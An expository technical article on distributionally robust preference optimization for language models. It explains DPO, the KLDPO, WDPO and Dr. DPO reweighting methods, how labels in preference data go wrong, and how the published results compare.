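# Distributionally Robust Preference Optimization by Worst-Case Reweighting of Comparison Pairs

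## Preference pairs, wrong labels and distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between responses when some of those comparisons are unreliable. A developer collects prompts, generates two responses to each, and asks a person or another model which response is better. Training then makes the winning responses more likely and the losing ones less likely, so a wrong label pushes the model towards the worse response. Robust methods train on altered versions of the dataset, in which some pairs count for more than others or some labels are treated as uncertain, and they limit how far these versions can differ from the original.

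The basic unit of data is the comparison pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as the winner.

### From a label to a loss

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It gives each response a hidden score r and sets the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 at

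P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. So under this model some labels go to the lower-scored response even when nobody makes a mistake, and many do when the scores are close.

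The older procedure fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (normally the same language model before this stage). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The penalized objective has a known optimum: the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, where π is the trained model's probability for the response and π_ref is the reference model's. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term drops out of the score gap. What remains is the margin:

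m = β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)].

The margin measures, on the log-odds scale, how strongly the model favours the labelled winner over the labelled loser. The model's implied probability for the recorded label is σ(m), and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

loss(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

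Before training, the model equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If a pair's loss later rises above 0.69, training on the rest of the data has moved the model against that pair's label.

DPO already gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong. The slope of the loss with respect to m is −σ(−m), so DPO weights each pair's gradient by the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

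One identity does a lot of work in the robust methods. Reversing a label swaps winner and loser, which changes the margin from m to −m. Since 1 + exp(m) = exp(m) × (1 + exp(−m)),

loss(−m) − loss(m) = log[(1 + exp(m)) / (1 + exp(−m))] = log exp(m) = m.

Reversing a label therefore changes the loss by exactly the margin. The reversal raises the loss a lot if the model strongly agrees with the label, barely changes it if the margin is near zero, and lowers it if the margin is negative. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) build a method on this difference, which they interpret as the log-odds of the model's current preference.

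### How labels go wrong

Nobody knows exactly what share of labels is wrong, because measuring it takes a better judge than the one who produced them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded choices in four preference datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer). The other 20–30% is only a rough guide to the error rate, because the reward model also makes mistakes. It presumably includes wrong labels, scoring errors and pairs with no clear winner. Datasets of code comparisons seem less affected, perhaps because a syntax error makes the worse answer obvious.

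In the simplest model of wrong labels, every label has the same probability ε (epsilon) of being reversed, called the flip rate. A rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button, equally often on easy and hard pairs, produces such errors. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) simulated them in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of pairs from a movie-review dataset. With 40% of the pairs swapped, DPO did clearly worse than on clean labels, and lowering β did not close the gap.

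Uniform label flips at any rate ε below one half weaken the preferences in the data without reversing them. If people prefer a response with probability p, it wins in the flipped labels with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is 0.77 for p = 0.95 and ε = 0.2. A model that fitted a large amount of such data perfectly would learn a margin of about 1.2 instead of the true 2.9, but it would still favour the right response.

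Real raters probably make more mistakes on hard choices. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reject a fixed flip rate as ungrounded and give every pair its own flip probability, which they estimate from the length of the responses, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model) and the difference between their implied rewards. Error that varies in this way is usually called instance-dependent noise, and its best-known form concentrates flips near ties. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this form on labels that record which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. Each label stays correct with probability σ(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in strength and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, a label is correct 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and about 95% of the time when it is 3.

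There is less direct evidence for the near-tie pattern than its popularity suggests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers. They picked the same side in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one answer "much" better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly" better (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with samples this small it could easily be due to chance.

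Flips near ties are also the hardest to repair. In the simulations of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), flipped labels were detected almost perfectly as the flips became more clear-cut, but no method could undo flips on close calls. The identity above suggests why. At a margin near zero, the loss is about 0.69 whichever way the label points, so the error doesn't show up in the loss. This also limits the damage any one such flip can do.

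Other labeling errors follow a feature of the text that has little to do with quality, and length is the best-documented example. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used a statistical technique to find the 100 labels that looked most length-biased in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons between assistant responses. Annotators then judged those pairs again without seeing the original labels. The responses originally labeled as better often contained factual errors, and the rejected ones were relatively more accurate.

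Estimates of how much length affects human preferences depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always preferring the longer answer reproduces 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a large public site for comparing chatbots, which is only about seven points above chance. The effect looks much larger in *JudgmentBench* (2026), which regenerated the weaker output in 300 matched comparisons to reverse which output was longer. Under the study's modelling assumption, about 66% of the raters' advantage over chance in picking the better output was associated with length.

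Length errors all favor the same direction, so more data does not average them out, and a model can learn the bias as if it were the preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also simulates label flips concentrated along a feature unrelated to the true preference. Once these flips reached 40% of the labels, none of the methods compared recovered the direction of the true preference.

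Annotators can also disagree without either being wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets that keep each annotator's vote. Annotators split on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where people had only slight preferences. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some people want the long answer and some want the short one, so neither label is wrong. A soft label q, an estimated probability that people prefer one response, would describe this pair accurately, but a dataset with one vote per pair cannot record it. Zhang and colleagues found errors in the responses for 14% of the splits in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, but they attribute most disagreement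 to individual taste.

The border between bias and taste is not sharp. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win over others of similar quality, and it attributes many biases in preference data to human judgment rather than annotation error.

### Training against a ball of distributions

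Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n recorded pairs, each with weight 1/n. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces that one set of weights with a whole set of nearby distributions and trains for the worst of them:

min over the model θ, max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ, of the average loss under Q.

P is the training data with equal weights, Q is an altered distribution, and D measures how far Q lies from P. The distributions within radius ρ (rho) of P form a ball around the data. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe the inner maximisation as an adversary who reweights the samples under a budget.

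Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this formula to comparison pairs, using the DPO loss. Their main concern is that the preferences of a model's users differ from those of the people who labelled its training data, by region, by demographic group and over time. A model that does well on every distribution in the ball should perform better when the users change.

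D determines which reweightings have a small divergence. Three divergences recur in the preference literature. The weights under Q are w₁, …, wₙ, which sum to 1.

| Divergence | Formula | Equal weights on two pairs become 30/70 | 1% of all weight moves onto one pair in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | sum of wᵢ log(n wᵢ) | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| Chi-squared | average of (n wᵢ − 1)² | 0.16 | 1.0 |
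| Total variation | half the sum of the absolute differences between wᵢ and 1/n | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Total variation is the share of weight that moves between pairs, whether it moves to one pair or to thousands. Chi-squared squares each pair's relative change, so it grows quickly when weight is concentrated on a few pairs. KL averages, under the new weights, the logarithm of the factor by which each pair's weight changed, and its sensitivity to concentration falls between the other two. The same ρ therefore allows different reweightings depending on the divergence. KL also depends on the order of its arguments, and *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* (2023) notes that some of the literature swaps them, which gives a different ball. With the order reversed, the KL divergence for the 30/70 change is 0.087 instead of 0.082.

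At ρ = 0 the ball contains only the training data, and DRO reduces to ordinary training. As ρ grows, Q can concentrate on fewer pairs. Under Blanchet and colleagues' definition, a divergence is infinite whenever Q puts weight on something absent from the data, so the ball contains only reweightings of the recorded pairs. Reweighting cannot reverse a recorded label unless the dataset also contains the same pair with the opposite label.

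### Two pairs

A dataset of two comparison pairs is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that partway through training the DPO losses are 0.1 and 1.0.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Margin m | 2.25 | −0.54 |
| Model's probability for the recorded label | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Loss if the label were reversed | 2.35 | 0.46 |
| Strength of pull in ordinary DPO, σ(−m) | 0.10 | 0.63 |

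The first pair is unremarkable. The second has a loss above 0.69, so the model has moved against the pair's label. There are two quite different explanations for this.

The label may be flipped. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives a real example in which a reward model had marked a wrong answer as the winner. The language model's implied reward was correctly higher for the right answer (−3.4) than for the wrong one (−8.9).

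Or the label may be correct and the model may not have learned it yet. Suppose a short, accurate answer beat a long, mistaken one in a dataset where long answers usually win. Most of the other pairs would teach the model to prefer the long answer, and this pair would be one of the few that teach it not to favor length over accuracy.

The loss alone cannot separate these cases, and knowing the flip rate would not remove the uncertainty. If flips were uniform at 20% and the model's probabilities were accurate, Bayes' rule would put the chance of a flip at about 30% for the second pair and under 3% for the first, so even the second pair's label would probably be correct. The model's probabilities may well be inaccurate, since the model is only halfway through training on the same imperfect data.

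The ball does not determine which pairs should get more weight either, because weights of 30/70 and 70/30 are equally far from 50/50. With a total variation radius of 0.2, maximising the average loss picks 30/70 and raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.73, while minimising it picks 70/30 and lowers the loss to 0.37. Maximising is pessimistic reweighting, which gives more weight to pairs the model contradicts, and minimising is optimistic reweighting, which gives them less.

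*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the statistician Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers, and that the optimistic version of DRO recovers many of the estimators in that tradition. Blanchet and colleagues base the choice between the pessimistic and optimistic versions on when the mismatch arises. If it arises after training, when the model meets a new population, the statistician should prepare for the worst and solve a min-max problem. If it arose before training, when errors entered the data, the statistician can look for a plausible clean version of the data and solve a min-min problem. The optimistic version has a weaker foundation, though, because its protection against corrupted data is justified by its resemblance to older robust estimators and not by first principles. For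 this reason, *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes it as "antithetical to a robust formulation" in the classical sense.

Preference data can have both problems at once, since raters make mistakes and future users differ from raters. The practical question is whether training should give the second pair more weight or less, and published methods called "distributionally robust" differ on this.

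## Raising the weight of pairs the model gets wrong

Pessimistic reweighting gives the second pair, which has a loss of 1.0, more weight than ordinary training does. The increase depends on the shape of the ball. The KL ball has the simplest formula, and the best-known method of this kind uses it.

### The worst weights in a KL ball

The adversary wants the weighted average loss to be as large as possible while the KL divergence from equal weights stays within ρ. The algebra is easier if the adversary pays for divergence at a price τ instead of facing a hard cap:

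maximise over w: (sum of wᵢ lossᵢ) − τ × KL(w).

The weights must sum to 1, which adds a multiplier μ. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives

lossᵢ − τ(log(n wᵢ) + 1) − μ = 0, so wᵢ = (1/n) exp((lossᵢ − μ − τ)/τ).

Only lossᵢ differs between pairs, so wᵢ is proportional to exp(lossᵢ/τ). Putting these weights back into the objective leaves

τ log(average of exp(loss/τ)),

and this is the quantity that a pessimistic KL method minimises over the model's parameters. The price τ is the temperature. For the hard cap, Xu and colleagues prove that the worst average loss in a ball of radius ρ is the minimum over τ of τρ + τ log(average of exp(loss/τ)). Every radius therefore has a matching temperature, but the match depends on the current losses and shifts as the model trains.

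On the two-pair dataset, with an ordinary weight written as 1, the formula gives these values:

| Temperature τ | Weight of first pair (loss 0.1) | Weight of second pair (loss 1.0) | Weighted average loss | KL divergence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

At τ = 0.1 the adversary puts practically all the weight on one pair. The KL divergence with two pairs is at most log 2, or 0.693, so it can hardly increase further.

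The DPO loss is −log σ(m), so exp(loss/τ) equals σ(m) raised to the power −1/τ. At τ = 1, a pair's weight is inversely proportional to the probability the model gives to its recorded label. The model gives the two labels 0.90 and 0.37, so the second pair weighs about 2.5 times as much as the first. At τ = 0.1, this ratio is raised to the tenth power, which makes it about 8,100.

This weighting multiplies the weight that DPO already gives each pair. In ordinary DPO, the second pair has between six and seven times the gradient weight of the first. With the reweighting at τ = 1, it has about 16 times the weight.

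### KLDPO

Xu and colleagues call their KL method KLDPO. Each training step does four things:

1. Compute the DPO loss of every pair.
2. Give each pair a weight proportional to exp((loss − mean loss)/τ).
3. Add up the losses using these weights.
4. Take a gradient step on the total.

Before training, every pair has a loss of 0.69, so all weights are equal and the first step is the same as in DPO. The reweighting grows stronger as the losses spread out, because τ stays fixed.

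In practice each step uses only a batch of pairs (128 in the Llama experiments), spread over several GPUs. The mean loss on one GPU would cover only a few pairs and give noisy weights, so the implementation first collects the losses from all GPUs. The adversary thus reweights 128 pairs at a time, which caps any single pair at 128 times its ordinary weight. Subtracting the mean loss in the second step has no effect if the code rescales the weights to sum to 1, because the constant cancels. Without rescaling, the subtraction does change the weights. By Jensen's inequality they then average more than 1, so a low temperature also acts as a higher learning rate.

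A more consequential detail is whether the gradient in the fourth step passes through the weights, which themselves depend on the model. The published algorithm and its implementation notes don't specify this. The mathematics does settle what should happen: differentiating τ log(average of exp(loss/τ)) gives the sum of wᵢ times the gradient of lossᵢ, with the weights treated as constants. Code that lets the gradient through follows a different objective, in which each pair's effective weight becomes

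wᵢ × [1 + (lossᵢ − weighted average loss)/τ].

Letting the gradient flow through the weights changes the effective weights of the two pairs at τ = 1 from 0.58 and 1.42 to 0.21 and 1.79, so the method favors high-loss pairs more strongly than its stated temperature implies. At τ = 0.3, the first pair's effective weight is about −0.18, so the training step raises the loss on a pair the model already gets right. Any pair whose loss is more than τ below the weighted average gets a negative effective weight, and KLDPO's published temperatures range from 0.005 to 0.1. A reimplementation should therefore stop the gradient at the weights.

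### What a fully flexible model learns

It may seem that a method which favours contradicted pairs would end up siding with the minority of the labels. If the model is flexible enough, it doesn't. Suppose the data contain many votes on the same two responses, A and B, and a share p of the votes favours A. Let s be the probability that the model gives to A. A vote for A then has loss −log s and a vote for B has loss −log(1 − s), so minimising the KL objective means minimising

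p s^(−1/τ) + (1 − p)(1 − s)^(−1/τ).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives p s^(−1/τ − 1) = (1 − p)(1 − s)^(−1/τ − 1). Collecting terms and taking logarithms,

log(s/(1 − s)) = [τ/(1 + τ)] × log(p/(1 − p)).

The fitted log-odds equal the observed log-odds times τ/(1 + τ). With many different pairs, the objective is the logarithm of an average of such terms. A model that can set each margin freely therefore minimises each term separately, so the result holds for every pair. Xu and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their objective.

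If 95% of the votes favour A, the observed log-odds are 2.9. KLDPO learns a margin of about 1.5 at τ = 1, which is 81% confidence in A, and about 0.27 at τ = 0.1, which is 57%. As τ falls, the margin shrinks towards zero but never changes sign.

Uniform label flips also shrink margins, adding to the shrinkage from KLDPO. With a 20% flip rate, true log-odds of 2.9 become 1.2 in the data, and KLDPO at τ = 1 reduces them further to 0.6. A method that corrected for flips would have to increase the margin.

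The formula also connects τ to DPO's parameter β. The margin is β times a gap in log-probabilities, so multiplying the fitted margin by τ/(1 + τ) has the same effect on the model as multiplying β by (1 + τ)/τ in ordinary DPO. At τ = 1, this doubles β. In this idealised case, KLDPO is equivalent to DPO with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model.

Real datasets usually have one vote per pair, so p is 0 or 1 and the formula puts the optimum at an infinite margin, as in ordinary DPO. Shrinkage then appears only to the extent that the model pools votes across similar pairs. A real model also can't fit every kind of pair at once, so reweighting can change which pairs it gets right. This is the only way reweighting could improve the model's choices and not just its confidence.

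### Other balls and group weights

The exponential weights are specific to the KL ball. Other balls give different weighting rules, and the differences matter most for the pairs with the highest losses.

With total variation, the adversary may move a share ρ of the total weight. In the worst case, it takes that weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and puts it all on the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of 64 pairs with ρ = 0.1, about six of the easiest pairs drop out, the hardest gets 7.4 times its ordinary weight, and the rest keep theirs. If the two highest losses are 3.0 and 2.9, the first pair gets all the extra weight and the second gets none, so the rule is sensitive to a single bad label.

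Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation for a different problem, where the prompts a model receives after deployment differ from those in its training data. They build robust versions of DPO and of both stages of the older procedure. For the reward model, each training step draws a batch, solves for the worst weights within it and takes a gradient step that treats those weights as fixed. In the second stage, the language model generates its own responses, and the adversary shifts weight to the prompts with the lowest reward, net of the penalty for drift. This stage uses no human labels, so a flipped label can harm it only through the reward model. They trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on one collection of preference data and tested them on two others. Accuracy improved on average, with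 a marked gain on reasoning.

The chi-squared ball leads to a familiar statistical quantity. Let dᵢ = n wᵢ − 1 be the relative change in each pair's weight. The dᵢ average to zero, and their squares average at most ρ. The increase in the average loss is the average of dᵢ × (lossᵢ − mean loss), and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it cannot exceed √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses. The adversary reaches that limit by making dᵢ proportional to lossᵢ − mean loss. The worst-case loss is therefore

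mean loss + √(ρ × variance of the losses).

In the two-pair example, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.45. At ρ = 0.16 the formula gives 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.73, which matches the 30/70 weights. The formula holds as long as no weight falls below zero. With a larger radius, the adversary drops the easiest pairs. Chi-squared weights grow linearly with a pair's loss, so one extreme pair gains much less than it would under exponential weights. For small changes in the weights, the KL and chi-squared versions nearly coincide, because the KL objective is approximately the mean loss plus the variance divided by 2τ.

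The adversary can also reweight groups of pairs instead of individual pairs. The objective becomes

min over θ, max over ω, of the sum over groups g of ω_g × (average loss in group g),

where the ω_g sum to 1. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, describe this as the approach of Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO), which Ramesh and colleagues published in 2024 for populations with different preferences. After each batch, training multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the group's loss and then rescales. Repeated over many steps, this gives the same kind of exponential weighting as KLDPO, applied to a handful of groups.

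A single wrong label matters less here, since one pair in a group of a thousand barely moves the group's average loss. But the method needs group labels, and it has trouble when some groups have noisier preference labels than others. If people agree 95% of the time in two groups, but 20% of the labels in the second group are flipped, a perfect fit leaves an average loss of 0.20 in the first group and 0.54 in the second. The adversary keeps raising the weight of the second group, although the model has nothing more to learn from it.

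### Moving pairs instead of reweighting them

Every ball so far contains only reweightings of the recorded pairs. A Wasserstein ball also includes datasets made of slightly altered pairs that nobody recorded, because the Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far.

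In Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), Xu and colleagues use a known approximation for small radii. The worst loss in the ball is close to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how fast the loss changes when the input changes:

average DPO loss + ρ × √(average of ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the pair‖²).

They take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, because text is discrete. In large-scale training they drop the square root and penalise each pair's squared gradient separately, because averages over the few pairs on each GPU were too noisy. They justify this as an upper bound, but this holds only if the average squared gradient exceeds 1.

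WDPO has no explicit weights, but it still emphasizes contradicted pairs. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is −σ(−m) times the gradient of the margin. If the margins of both pairs in the example are equally sensitive to the input, the squared penalty is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.40 for the second. The model can lower the penalty by fitting the second pair or by making its margin less sensitive to small changes in wording. Each step needs two gradient computations, and this computation kept Xu and colleagues from testing WDPO on their largest model.

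### How much data the robust versions need

Robust training has weaker statistical guarantees than ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues prove that with n pairs, the parameters learned by KLDPO or WDPO lie within a distance of order n^(−1/4) of those that unlimited data would give, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust versions and four times as much for DPO. The KLDPO bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially as the temperature falls. Both results assume a simplified language model whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, and data that cover every direction in feature space.

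The slower rate may come from the proof rather than the methods. Xu and colleagues leave a better rate as an open question. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) reports that a finer analysis gives KLDPO and WDPO a squared error of order d/n up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters, so the error shrinks at the ordinary n^(−1/2) rate.

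Either way, the bounds concern the distance to the robust optimum. They do not show that this optimum serves new users well. If labels are flipped, more data brings the model closer to the margins that the flipped labels imply, and KLDPO shrinks those margins further.

### Tests under preference shift

Xu and colleagues tested their methods, KLDPO and WDPO, by training on one preference and evaluating on another. In the smallest experiment, GPT-2 continued short texts, and a reward model scored the results for emotions such as anger and fear. The training labels mostly favoured fear, and the evaluation shifted gradually towards anger. DPO's performance fell markedly as the preference shifted, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed roughly level. In the second experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned from labels based on two qualities at a time, such as truthfulness and complexity.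 Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures of quality, three of which were not used in the training labels.

Jian and Yang tested their method, TPO, on a more detailed version of the emotion experiment. TPO combines group weights, altered prompts and a limit on how far each label can be trusted. The training reward was 80% fear and 20% anger. They used one test set drawn like the training data and four shifted ones: a different mix of six text clusters, prompts with synonyms swapped in, a reward of 80% anger, and all three changes at once. They measured how often each model preferred the right response, over three random seeds. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on two of the test sets, and each method's average rank among seven methods over all five (1 is best).

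| Method | Qwen 0.5B, no shift | Qwen 0.5B, reward shift | Rank | Llama 1B, no shift | Llama 1B, reward shift | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 82.9 | 5.30 | 88.8 | 86.9 | 4.15 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 82.2 | 6.50 | 84.2 | 82.9 | 7.00 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.0 | 3.20 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 5.80 |
| Group weights only | 84.9 | 82.3 | 5.25 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 3.50 |

Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, uses optimistic reweighting and ranks last on both models, below plain DPO. It learned less from these labels to begin with, trailing DPO by two to five points even when nothing shifts. The labels came unaltered from a reward model, so a method that discounts surprising labels had no errors to discount. When the reward changes, Dr. DPO loses fewer points than DPO (2.6 against 3.9 on Qwen, 1.3 against 1.8 on Llama), so its low rank isn't evidence that optimistic reweighting makes a model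 fragile under shift.

The evidence for WDPO is also mixed. Under the reward shift, WDPO lost less than one point on Qwen and ended with a higher score than DPO, but on Llama it lost more than DPO and ended with a lower score. DPO lost only two to four points even when the reward was nearly reversed, so a robust method had little room to improve on it in this test. The comparison did not include KLDPO.

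The KL ball also fits this kind of shift poorly. When preferences change, the ranking of the same two responses can reverse, and reweighting recorded pairs can represent this only if some recorded labels already have the reversed ranking. Jian and Yang labelled the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, so no pair has an opposing label to upweight. Protection has to come from other pairs that happen to reflect the new preference.

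### The Open LLM Leaderboard

KLDPO's most striking results come from benchmarks that don't measure preferences. Xu and colleagues had Llama models write ten responses to each prompt in HelpSteer2, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. They then tested the trained models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover following explicit instructions (IFEval), hard reasoning puzzles (BBH), competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), multi-step reasoning about stories (MuSR) and professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

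For the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 raised IFEval from 0.62 to 0.75 and MATH from 0.03 to 0.22, while MuSR fell from 0.44 to 0.36. Jian and Yang later evaluated the same Llama model on the same six tests after ordinary DPO. Scores below are in per cent.

| Test | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62 | 75 | 75.4 |
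| BBH | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| MATH | 3 | 22 | 19.5 |
| GPQA | 29 | 31 | 30.0 |
| MuSR | 44 | 36 | 38.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

The last two columns are within three points of each other on every test, including MuSR, where KLDPO did worse than its own baseline. So the gain over DPO in the original experiment is about the same size as the gap between two runs of plain DPO.

Jian and Yang used UltraFeedback prompts, one epoch, β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64. Xu and colleagues used HelpSteer2 prompts, β = 0.01, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 128, and they compared the models after two epochs. Both groups took the best and worst responses as scored by ArmoRM. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to name one cause, but β is a strong candidate. At β = 0.01, a margin of 1 requires the model to change its relative log-probability for two responses by 100,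 so DPO can drift very far from the reference model while it fits the labels. The DPO baseline's MATH score of 3% suggests that it had lost abilities it started with, and two more epochs of DPO lowered its IFEval score further, from 0.62 to 0.53.

KLDPO would limit that drift. Once the model fits a pair better than the rest of the batch, the pair's weight drops and it stops affecting training. In the idealised case above, τ = 0.01 and β = 0.01 act like ordinary DPO with β near 1. If that is what happened, a higher β alone might have produced most of the gain. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.01 in all their Llama runs, so they did not test this.

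KLDPO's gains on the smaller models are harder to dismiss. It raised IFEval from 55% to 74% on a 3-billion-parameter model, well above the 61.5% that Jian and Yang report for plain DPO, and from 48% to 56% on a 1-billion-parameter model, where they report 51.3%. WDPO did less well when others ran it. Xu and colleagues found that it slightly improved IFEval on the 1-billion model, to between 49% and 52%. In Jian and Yang's test it scored 47.9%, below plain DPO, and averaged 28.0% over the six tests, compared with 28.3% for plain DPO.

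### Outliers and flipped labels

The main objection to pessimistic reweighting is that the pairs with the highest losses are often mislabeled. Suppose people prefer the better response 95% of the time, 20% of the labels are flipped at random, and the model has learned the true preference exactly. The recorded label then contradicts the model in 23% of the pairs, and more than four in five of these are flips. At τ = 1, a contradicted pair weighs 19 times as much as a pair whose label agrees with the model, because the model gives its label a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.95. Flipped labels make up 20% of the pairs but receive about 70% of the weight. Lower temperatures make this worse, and so does a better model, because a wrong label has a higher loss when the model is more confident.

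The result for flexible models weakens the objection a little. When flips are uniform, the extra weight pulls margins towards zero without reversing them, so the model still picks the right response but with less confidence. Flips concentrated on one kind of pair are more dangerous. A model with limited capacity may then fit the flipped pairs at the expense of correct ones, and the adversary keeps adding weight to the flipped pairs as long as their loss stays high.

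The reply is that these methods address shift between the training population and later users, not label errors. Xu and colleagues mention noisy feedback as a weakness of preference training, but they distinguish their methods from Wu and colleagues' work on noisy data.

Suppose the longer response wins in 80% of the pairs and length is the only feature available to the model. Ordinary DPO learns a margin of 1.39 in favour of the longer response, and KLDPO at τ = 1 learns half of that.

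| What the other 20% are | What the model meets later | Average loss, DPO | Average loss, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real preferences of a minority | Half of users prefer short answers | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Flipped labels | All users prefer long answers | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The training data are identical in both rows. If the dissenting votes are real and that minority grows, KLDPO is the better choice. If they are errors, it does almost twice as badly. The losses are not enough to tell which case applies, so the choice has to rest on knowing how people produced the labels. Xu and colleagues did not test the second row, because they took their labels from reward models and did not flip any.

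## Lowering the weight of pairs the model disagrees with

If most contradicted labels are errors, training should give them less weight. Dr. DPO (Wu et al., ICLR 2025) does this by optimistic reweighting in a KL ball. Its abstract describes the method as "optimizing against worst-case pairwise scenarios", a mismatch that is due to a difference in sign.

### The most favourable weights in the ball

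Wu and colleagues begin with the standard robust formula, which maximises the training loss over the ball. Their own objective keeps the maximum but puts a different quantity inside it:

maximise over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ: the average of log σ(m) under Q.

Here log σ(m) is the log-likelihood of the recorded label, which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. The distribution with the largest log-likelihood therefore has the smallest loss. An appendix to the paper notes that the maximised quantity is "traditionally a loss" but varies between applications.

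The weights follow by the same steps as for KLDPO. The problem, with a price β' on divergence, is now

minimise over w: (sum of wᵢ lossᵢ) + β' × KL(w),

and the solution makes wᵢ proportional to exp(−lossᵢ/β'), which equals σ(mᵢ)^(1/β'). Putting these weights back gives the quantity that training minimises:

Dr. DPO loss = −β' log(average of exp(−loss/β')).

This is KLDPO's objective with −β' in place of τ. On the two-pair dataset, with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the two methods give opposite weights.

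| Temperature | KLDPO weights | Weighted average loss | Dr. DPO weights | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 and 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.04 and 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.58 and 1.42 | 0.74 | 1.42 and 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 and 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 and 0.0002 | 0.10 |

Wu and colleagues use the same two losses in a toy example where the pair with the loss of 1.0 has a flipped label. At β' = 0.1, they report weights of about 0.0 for the flipped pair and 2.0 for the other. The weighted log-likelihoods then sum to −0.2, which is better than the −1.1 for equal weights, so these weights are not the worst-case distribution that they conclude they are. The worst case at this temperature puts all the weight on the flipped pair and gives a sum of −2.0.

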